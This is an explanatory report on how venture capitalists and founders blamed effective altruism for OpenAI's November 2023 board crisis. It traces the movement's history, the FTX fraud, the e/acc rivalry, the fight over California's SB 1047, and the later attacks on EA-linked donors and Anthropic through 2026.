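# What venture capitalists and founders said against effective altruism after the OpenAI board crisis

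## Effective altruism, AI safety and the five days at OpenAI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun by Oxford philosophers around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and on 22 November it took him back. This report calls those five days the board crisis. Two of the directors who fired Altman had ties to effective altruism, and several prominent investors and founders blamed the movement for the crisis. They were still attacking the movement three years later. To follow their accusations, readers need to know what effective altruists believe, why some of them work on the dangers of AI, and what happened at OpenAI during the crisis.

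### From bednets to AI

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace effective altruism to Giving What We Can, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement argues for choosing charities carefully because some do far more good than others. According to its introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. By this reasoning, a donor who values both lives equally should give abroad, where the money goes about 180 times as far.

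Effective altruists look for problems that are large, that other people neglect, and that more effort could help solve. In a 2018 talk, MacAskill named three that he thought met these criteria unusually well: global health, factory farming and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Karen Hao recounts the talk in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her history of OpenAI, and puts expected value at the centre of the movement's thinking.

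The expected value of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how good or bad it would be, so an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one if its effects are large enough. If humanity survives for one per cent of the billion or so years for which the Earth should stay habitable, with about as many people per century as in recent times, at least a quadrillion people have yet to be born. On those figures, a project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives in expectation, which no bednet programme can match. The weak point of this argument is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure and a sceptic can put at zero.

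This kind of reasoning supports longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many, but not all, effective altruists hold this view. People can worry about AI without holding it, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now.

AI appealed to effective altruists partly because so few others were working on its risks. They were specifically worried about alignment, the problem of making sure AI systems keep serving human values once they equal or surpass human abilities. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that only a few thousand researchers work on alignment even now, while hundreds of thousands or more are making the systems more powerful. Alignment is one part of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including extinction. Much of the early money came from Open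 Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism. Its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

AI never became effective altruism's only cause. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson concedes that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it. He says it is false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and adds that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

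### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried had already damaged the movement's reputation by the time of the board crisis. As a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had lunch with MacAskill, who persuaded him to "earn to give", or get rich in order to donate the money. Hao summarises the arithmetic from MacAskill's 2013 paper on the idea. A high earner might fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined. If half the good the donor would have done there would have happened anyway, the donor is forty times as useful as the charity worker (2 × 10 × 2). Hao fairly calls the inputs arbitrary, though the argument still holds for a wide range of other values.

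Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became a billionaire and the movement's best-known member. Early in 2022 he announced the FTX Future Fund, which was to give away between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year. Yearly spending on AI safety research with effective altruist backing passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, largely because of that fund and Open Philanthropy. It had averaged less than half that over the previous seven years.

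FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. A New York jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board fired Altman. A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

How far the FTX fraud counts against effective altruism depends on whether Bankman-Fried believed in it. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023), a column in *Fortune*, treats the high-minded talk at FTX as a cover for robbery. If so, the fraud reveals more about Bankman-Fried than about the philosophy. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023) offers a reading less favorable to the philosophy, in which a person who sets out to make as much money as possible, as fast as possible, to give it away has an incentive to cut corners.

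In April 2018, early employees of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, who were themselves close to effective altruism, tried to force him out over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. When they failed, they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bankman-Fried was a trustee of the Centre's American branch and remained one until 2019, according to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023). Both critics and defenders of effective altruism can use the episode, since some effective altruists saw the danger more than four years before FTX collapsed, but one of the movement's central organisations was slow to act on it.

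After FTX collapsed, many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists. When the news from OpenAI broke, the press was quick to compare it to FTX. Roberts opened by saying that a hot startup run by a man named Sam had imploded two Novembers in a row.

### Hostility before the crisis

Some of the hostility was unrelated to fraud and came from effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, an online movement whose adherents want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Its name parodies effective altruism. Hao writes that it started largely as a joke and became a creed in which rapid progress is a moral duty. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, most people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism through Bankman-Fried and of e/acc through the board crisis. Inside the industry, the two camps had already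 been trading insults for some time.

Two of those insults recur throughout the dispute. "Doomer" refers to someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity, and "decel", short for "decelerationist", refers to someone said to want technology slowed. People often use the terms interchangeably, but someone can believe AI is dangerous without wanting to slow its development. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation very seriously and still built frontier AI systems.

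Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the most widely read case against the doomers. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that AI is mathematics and code, without motives, so fearing that it will decide to kill people is a category error. He complained that the people predicting catastrophe offered no testable hypothesis and could not describe what evidence would prove them wrong. He divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who were sincere believers, and "bootleggers", businesses that stood to profit from rules that kept out competitors. He took the terms from the two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. He described a cult among the believers and pointed out that Bankman-Fried had been one of its donors.

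The argument about motives does not settle whether AI is inherently safe, since researchers worried about alignment mostly fear systems that competently pursue badly chosen goals, which requires no malice or inner life. The bootlegger test also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and would gain from light regulation. The complaint about testability was harder to dismiss in 2023, when the feared systems did not yet exist.

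"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Andreessen published in October 2023, a month before the board crisis, was broader and angrier. He listed ideas he regarded as enemies of technology and of life, with existential risk near the top, alongside sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. He also wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. His list of the movement's patron saints included two pseudonymous e/acc accounts. Andreessen's circle therefore already had a likely culprit in mind when they looked for someone to blame for the crisis.

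In the spring of 2023, Altman called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". That May, he joined hundreds of AI researchers and public figures in signing a statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. He evidently saw no contradiction between disliking the movement and sharing, at least in public, its best-known fear about AI.

### A charity in control of a company

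OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. They had considered a government project, which they thought unworkable, and an ordinary startup, which they rejected because they did not want a single for-profit company to control an intelligence greater than humanity's. Donations could not cover research at the scale they wanted, so in 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors but capped each investor's returns. The cap for the first backers was a hundred times their investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, held a minority stake and had no seat on the board.

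The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people in every area) benefits all of humanity. Obsolete describes this as a fiduciary duty to humanity instead of to investors or employees. The independent directors owned no shares, and they could properly make a decision that cost investors a fortune. The bylaws allowed a majority of the board to remove any director in writing, without a formal meeting or warning.

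Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without replacement, which brought the board down to six.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Chief executive again, without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Back at the company, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Off the board |
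| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Still a director |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology | Off the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Off the board |

### 17 to 22 November 2023

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Altman learned of it on a video call, with a few minutes' notice. OpenAI (2023) publicly attributed the decision to a board review, which had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours, and three senior researchers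 followed him. Microsoft had almost no warning.

On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that Altman's firing was caused by a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything to do with safety practices. By then investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the board had begun to discuss it with him.

The talks continued at OpenAI's offices on Sunday, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. They failed, and the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear, too, denied that a specific disagreement over safety had caused the firing, but he did not give the reason for it.

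Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman their own new research division. On Monday 20 November, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and the two men returned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed (roughly 97 per cent). Sutskever, who had helped lead the firing three days earlier, also signed and publicly apologised for his part in it.

The letter is good evidence that the board had lost the employees' support, but weaker evidence about who was right. Most of the signatories knew no more than the public about the directors' reasons. They also had money at stake, because the firing had disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By that Monday, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had already written about the possibility of "some EA, decel, AI safety coup",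 in a post that Roberts quoted.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a provisional board whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay on. Altman gave up his own board seat for the time being and agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

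## What investors and founders said in 2023 and 2024

The first attacks came while almost nobody outside OpenAI's board knew why it had fired Altman. Most appeared on X, formerly Twitter, and several did not mention effective altruism. Late on Friday 17 November, the angel investor Ron Conway called the firing a "Board coup". He wrote that it was "shocking" and "irresponsible", and that nothing like it had happened since Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985.

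Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, quoted Conway the next day. They also repeated a theory, already circulating, that linked the firing to OpenAI's nonprofit origins and to a wider split between accelerationists and doomers. In the quoted remarks, Conway objected to how the directors had treated Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's staff. He did not mention any part of the theory or speculate about the directors' beliefs.

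### The first weekend

Brian Armstrong of Coinbase blamed effective altruism conditionally. His post began "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI". In that case, he wrote, the board had "torched $80B of value" and destroyed a star of American capitalism, and investors would sue.

Roberts quoted only that opening sentence. Blockchain Tipsheet's *Coinbase CEO Armstrong On OpenAI Drama; FDIC's Gruenberg Under Pressure* quoted more of the post, in which Armstrong urged every talented employee to quit and join whatever Altman and Brockman started next. He advised the founders of that company to "skip the woke non-profit board, eject the decels/EAs, maintain founder control", to avoid "nonsensical regulation", and to let nobody make them feel guilty for building something good.

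Armstrong was prudent to write "if", given that OpenAI's executives denied that safety was the cause, but his advice would have founders keep effective altruists off their boards whatever had happened at OpenAI. He also treated effective altruists, decels and AI safety as one thing, and added "woke", a word for left-wing social politics that has little to do with any of them.

Armstrong's $80 billion figure is a fair measure of what investors and staff stood to lose, but the directors had no duty to protect that value. His business was cryptocurrency, and neither Roberts nor Blockchain Tipsheet mentions any investment of his in OpenAI.

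Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. Lichtenberg (2023) reports in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen also reposted a thread that originated with Matt Parlmer, the founder and chief executive of General Fabrication, a Michigan company. Parlmer told "Doomer people" that "you shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and predicted that polite company would shut them out for quite some time.

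A repost is weaker evidence of someone's opinion than a post, though Andreessen's slogan leaves little doubt about which side he took. Neither man mentions effective altruists in the words quoted here, and "doomer" covers many people with no connection to the movement.

In a reply to Parlmer, an account called "Beff Jezos" described the firing as the outcome of a long-standing plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." The account said that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and that founders should make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". The quoted reply contains no evidence of a plan, but it is the clearest early statement of the idea that sympathy with effective altruism should count against a director.

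Few readers knew at the time who ran the "Beff Jezos" account. As Fortune (2023) recounted, Forbes revealed in December that it belonged to Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, a startup that designs AI hardware. Andreessen had named the account as one of the patron saints of techno-optimism in October. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one of its boasts, about building a conduit for a "thermodynamic god".

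Verdon stood to gain financially from enthusiasm for AI. According to The Free Press, he announced $14.1 million of seed funding for Extropic after Forbes had named him, and his investors included Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, also lists Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, among Extropic's owners. Tan and Gomez both attacked effective altruism within days of the firing. Three of the movement's critics that November therefore had a financial connection to the same small company. This is a reason not to treat them as wholly independent, though it isn't evidence that they coordinated.

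David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Elon Musk, wrote that Altman should return and that "founders and investors who have skin in the game" should replace the directors. He also wanted the nonprofit to become a C-corp, the usual legal form of an American for-profit company, and Musk to receive shares for putting in the first $40 million or more.

All four demands are about control and ownership. Sacks mentioned neither effective altruism nor the dangers of AI, though Lichtenberg read him as speaking for a Silicon Valley tired of both doomers and nonprofits. "Skin in the game" is an awkward standard because Altman himself held no equity in OpenAI, and the independent directors had none by design.

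Effective altruists noticed the anger almost immediately. In *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a thread on the movement's main online forum, one participant warned that they might soon face hostility in "one of the most EA-friendly places in the world". Another was glad of the firing if the directors believed Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction. Others were nearly as harsh as the investors, including one who called the episode "another SBF situation", after Sam Bankman-Fried, in which effective altruists had gained control of billions of dollars and acted irresponsibly. Several replied that it was too early to judge, since the directors had not given their reasons. So the charge that effective altruists were unfit to govern companies had some support inside the movement before most of the well-known investors made it.

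### Khosla's op-ed and Thanksgiving week

Vinod Khosla co-founded Sun Microsystems, runs the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor. His firm invested $50 million in 2019, according to Rajvanshi (2024), *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*. By Monday 20 November he had published an opinion piece in The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He blamed the board members' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" for a decision that he said could have delayed the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

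Khosla's sentence is more careful than its reputation suggests. He wrote that the directors "could have" set AI back, and by writing "misapplication" he allowed that somebody might apply effective altruism well. But he called effective altruism the religion of the board members in general, when only two of the four who fired Altman had known ties to the movement.

Khosla also complained that titles like Helen Toner's, "Director of Strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology", give people a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. He argued in The Information that the best companies follow the vision of founders who "put everything on the line". He accepted that founders sometimes abuse their position, but thought the benefits of good ones far outweigh the risks of bad ones.

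That may be true of founders on average, and an investor with a large portfolio can reasonably act on it, because a few great successes pay for many failures. But a board has only one chief executive to judge, and if directors have come to distrust that person, the average is little help in deciding what to do.

On Wednesday 22 November, the day Altman returned, Aidan Gomez criticised the "self righteousness" of effective altruism in a letter to Cohere's staff. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere's CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) first reported the letter, and a company spokesperson confirmed its contents to Brownell for *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal* (2023). Gomez wrote that people who believe they are uniquely qualified to save humanity "tend to be willing to take extreme actions towards that end". He added that Cohere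 was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators".

Gomez had a commercial reason to contrast his company with OpenAI, a direct competitor. The same letter criticized AI startups that accept conditional investment from cloud computing providers, and OpenAI had such a partnership with Microsoft. But his opinion of AI risk predated the letter. Fortune (2023) had reported in June that he thought fears of human extinction were overblown and distracted people from the technology's real risks.

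Gomez's psychological point about extreme actions applies equally to founders who believe that their company alone can bring about an age of plenty. To make it a criticism of effective altruists in particular, he would have needed to show that they hold such a belief about themselves more often, or act on it more drastically, than other ambitious people in the industry.

*How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), published in the *Wall Street Journal* the same day, quoted Garry Tan calling effective altruism a "virtue signal philosophy". The phrase suggests that effective altruists cared more about appearing good than doing good, whereas Gomez and Khosla thought they believed in their cause too strongly. Both criticisms could be true of different people in the movement, but Tan's is a poor description of a director who gives up influence over one of the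 world's most valuable startups for the sake of a principle. Tan had a connection to Altman as well as to Extropic, since Altman used to run Y Combinator.

OpenAI also distanced itself from the movement, telling the *Journal* that effective altruism was not one of the company's values. Before the crisis, it had claimed that none of its directors were effective altruists, which Obsolete rejects because of Toner's and McCauley's extensive connections to the movement.

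Some OpenAI executives regarded effective altruism as a liability even before investors could blame it for Altman's firing. *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites *Journal* reporting on private messages that executives exchanged roughly two days before the board acted. They wrote that effective altruism was the real problem and that the company needed to shed its associations with the movement. Sutskever was in the channel and could read the messages.

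Mike Solana, the founder of the technology publication Pirate Wires, wrote the longest and rudest attack of the week. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, published as Altman returned, he claimed that a group of "decel cult members" had taken over the nonprofit and tried to cripple the company to save the world from a demon. He called effective altruists "a kind of doomsday cult" and introduced the movement to his readers with the words "just say no".

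Along with the insults, Solana offered a theory of how a philosophy of charity could lead to a boardroom coup. He argued that effective altruists had begun by looking for important causes that lacked money, and that extinction by AI had gradually crowded out the others. In his account, the directors owned no shares and so could not pursue profit. They pursued status instead, which only other members of a small and insular group could give them. This theory proposed a mechanism, which Khosla had not done when he used the label "religion", but Solana had no direct evidence that any director had voted to impress other effective altruists.

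He was also one of the few critics to apply the accusation to his own side. He noted that Silicon Valley had united behind Altman so quickly that hardly anyone asked whether Microsoft should control such a powerful technology. "Our own cult, perhaps?" he wrote. He still thought Microsoft would probably have been the better owner.

### December 2023

The crisis gave e/acc some respectability among people who ran companies and funds. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen, Tan, the Notion co-founder Chris Prucha and the Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee among those whose attention e/acc caught, and some of them added "e/acc" to their names or profiles online. The article identifies AI safety and effective altruism as separate but closely related adversaries of e/acc, a distinction that few of the investors and founders made.

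Prucha told The Free Press that e/acc was fighting a "two-front war", to save San Francisco and to defeat the AI doomers. Antonio García Martínez, another founder, complained in the same article that big technology companies used AI safety as an excuse to "keep a lot of start-up upstarts from competing". This is Andreessen's "bootleggers" argument, directed at Google, Apple and Facebook, and whether it is right doesn't depend on effective altruism.

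On 12 December Khosla returned to the subject on stage at *Fortune*'s Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk* (Robison, 2023) quotes him describing misinformed directors "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He did not mention misapplication this time. He also judged OpenAI much better off than it had been a month earlier.

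He also attacked the belief he thought was behind the firing. He accepted that a sentient AI might kill everyone, but thought this about as likely as an asteroid wiping out humanity, and called the subject "not worthy of a conversation". He was far more worried about China, because he expected whoever won the AI race to win the economic race over the next 25 years.

Khosla's case against slowing AI down relies on both judgments. Slowing down is reckless if China is a serious threat and the machines are harmless, but it does little harm if China is no threat. The case therefore depends on the asteroid comparison, for which Robison reports no argument. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and tracking objects in space. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people, so the comparison gives little support for Khosla's confidence.

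Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, spoke at the same conference that day. He too had invested early in OpenAI, and had sat on its board until earlier that year. He called the firing "a failure of board governance", praised Altman and said he was glad to see him back. He agreed with Khosla that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, but thought people should pay attention to those risks. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, drew a lesson about governance from the crisis: "Don't have weird corporate structures." Neither man brought up religion or effective altruism in the remarks that Robison's article reports.

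### California's AI bill in 2024

The next large fight was over Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or to attack critical infrastructure, and to report safety incidents. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

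Opponents who wanted to blame effective altruism for the bill could point to one of its co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group that receives money from Open Philanthropy.

Someone posted a list of supporters of California's AI bill SB-1047 who had links to effective altruism, including organisations funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tan, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, July 2024). Y Combinator had campaigned against the bill. Tan's reply identified some of the people behind the bill but did not explain what was wrong with requiring safety tests.

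Most of the opposition Goldman describes was about the bill itself. Critics called its language vague. They said it regulated models when it should regulate their uses, exposed developers to liability for what customers did with their products, and would burden startups and open-source developers. Daniel Jeffries, chief executive of the startup Kentaurus AI, objected to "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill. Even Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had a reputation for taking AI safety seriously, thought this kind of regulation was too early.

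Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made its formal argument on the same grounds in a letter to Wiener of 2 August. The firm called the aim of protecting Californians laudable but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in technology. The letter's opening is far more polite than the manifesto the firm's co-founder had published ten months earlier.

In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accuses the firm of spreading two main falsehoods in its campaign: that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly cause certain harms, and that a provision for emergency shutdowns would kill open-source AI. The bill's text supports Lovely on the first. It originally required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full certainty, and a later amendment lowered the standard to reasonable care. Neither claim concerned effective altruism.

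Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that partners at Andreessen Horowitz were among the bill's critics, and that developers sympathetic to e/acc tried to organise the AI community against it. People who disliked effective altruism campaigned against the bill, but they could make their case to legislators without mentioning the movement.

The fullest argument against the bill that named effective altruism came from Dean Ball, a policy writer and not an investor. Solana's Pirate Wires published his article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, as the bill neared its final vote. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He thought effective altruists had worried about AI together for so long that they had built an echo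 chamber. Legislators listened to them early on because few other groups had turned up.

Ball also described a conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center, had co-founded a company that might have sold services to help developers comply with the law. After Pirate Wires reported this, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake. The complaint was reasonable, but it also applied to investors in AI companies, since regulation would have cost those companies money. Hendrycks made a similar point when he said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

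Ball was right that opposition to the bill was broad. It included Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats in Congress, who had no obvious quarrel with effective altruists. But support for the bill extended beyond the small movement he described. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, supported it, and neither owes his reputation to effective altruism. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

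That month *Time* published Khosla's harshest criticism, from an August interview with Rajvanshi. He said he had been vocal about the need to get rid of "EA nuts" on OpenAI's board, "who were really just religious bigots". Over ten months he had first complained of the misapplication of a religion, then of the wrong religion, and finally of religious bigotry, although Altman had won long before and the directors he meant had already left the board.

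In the same interview, Khosla supported AI safety research. He said that researchers were making progress in explaining how AI models reach their answers, but were nowhere near where they needed to be. He thought safety research should be the main recipient of national funding for universities in this area. He considered President Biden's executive order on AI reasonably balanced, and opposed only the demand that researchers fully work out how to explain models before companies release them. Many effective altruists would agree with much of this. Khosla disagreed with people who would give up large benefits, or lose ground to China, because of a risk he considered remote.

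### Which charges recur

The table shows which of four charges each of twelve investors and founders made in the quoted statements. "Yes" means the speaker made the charge outright, "arguably" means the statement can be read that way, and a dash means the statement does not contain the charge. The column on fitness to govern includes criticism of how OpenAI's directors behaved, even if the speaker did not connect it to effective altruism. The table does not count reposts.

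| Speaker | Religion or cult | Against progress | Unfit to govern | AI risk is mistaken | EA named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Conway | – | – | Yes | – | No |
| Brian Armstrong | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen | – | Arguably | – | – | No |
| Matt Parlmer | – | – | Arguably | – | No |
| Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos") | – | Arguably | Yes | – | Yes |
| David Sacks | – | – | Yes | – | No |
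| Vinod Khosla | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aidan Gomez | Arguably | – | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Garry Tan | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Mike Solana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reid Hoffman | – | – | Yes | – | No |
| Aaron Levie | – | – | – | – | No |

This is a sample of quoted statements, not a survey of the industry. Reporters prefer to quote vivid posts, and investors who sided with the board or had no opinion are missing. The statements differ greatly in length. Khosla's row combines an article, a talk and an interview, while Andreessen's is based on a single slogan, so a dash may only mean that the speaker was brief. Some entries are debatable. For example, Gomez gets an "arguably" under religion because Bloomberg summarised his letter as calling the movement dogmatic, although the words it quotes do not compare the movement to a religion.

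The most common charge was unfitness to govern, which seven of the twelve made outright and two more arguably made. Three said outright that the directors or their allies stood in the way of progress, and three dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe. Only two, Khosla and Solana, explicitly called effective altruism a religion or a cult. Tan's accusation of insincerity fits none of the four columns, and Levie blamed OpenAI's structure.

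Half of the speakers named effective altruism. Conway, Sacks and Hoffman condemned the board without naming it, which suggests that the firing would have angered investors even if no director had ties to the movement. But everyone who outright made one of the other three charges also named effective altruism. These speakers used it to explain the board's motive at a time when the directors had not given a convincing explanation.

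Financial interest explains less of the difference than one might expect. Khosla and Hoffman had both invested early in OpenAI, wanted Altman back and thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. But at the same conference on the same day, Khosla blamed the wrong religion and Hoffman blamed poor governance.

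## What they said in 2025 and 2026, and how officials took it up

David Sacks called for new directors at OpenAI in November 2023 without mentioning effective altruism. Two years later, as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (the press called the post "czar"), he was accusing the movement's donors of turning Americans against AI. He also had a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, so it is hard to separate what he said as an official from what he said as an investor.

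### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks made the accusation in a post on X in early November 2025, reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. By her count, they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy had given by far the most.

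Sacks called these groups and their donors the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that their "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI and reshaped the American debate. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt's point about the donors matters even if nobody coordinates the groups, because a legislator who hears the same warning from ten organisations may take it for ten independent opinions when one foundation funds most of those organisations. She concludes that the ecosystem is "top down" and not a grassroots movement.

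But the $1 billion was for studying or reducing a risk, which is different from paying for publicity. Open Philanthropy has funded technical research on alignment, including at AI companies. In 2017 it gave a reported $30 million to OpenAI itself (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Bankman-Fried's giving ended when FTX collapsed, three years before Sacks wrote.

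The poll is weaker evidence. It compares two countries that differ in many ways besides American philanthropists' spending, and it cannot show whether American opinion changed when the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, a campaign to frighten Americans about godlike machines has not given most of them that fear.

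Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work aims to advance science and technology, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that AI poses unprecedented risks. It did not dispute being the largest donor in that reply.

### From OpenAI's directors to Anthropic

Sacks's post was about donors and advocacy groups, but in 2026 the main target became Anthropic, a company whose connections to effective altruism were easy to find. Scribner cites a *Time* investigation that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

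New ties between the movement and Anthropic were still forming. A week before Sacks's accusation made the news, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the movement's largest funder for the company. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and had led a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, especially those about AI. At Anthropic he was to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles that guide it.

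Anthropic's leaders denied belonging to the movement. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying of effective altruism in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has also insisted that he is not a member. OpenAI had distanced itself in much the same way in 2023. Despite the two executives' denials, Anthropic's staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, but critics needed more evidence than those ties to show that it explained the company's decisions.

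### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides later fell out over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

The first insult in the dispute was "woke", which Brian Armstrong had called OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that "Department of War AI will not be woke", using the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Angelo (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* that in late February Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept his terms or lose the contract.

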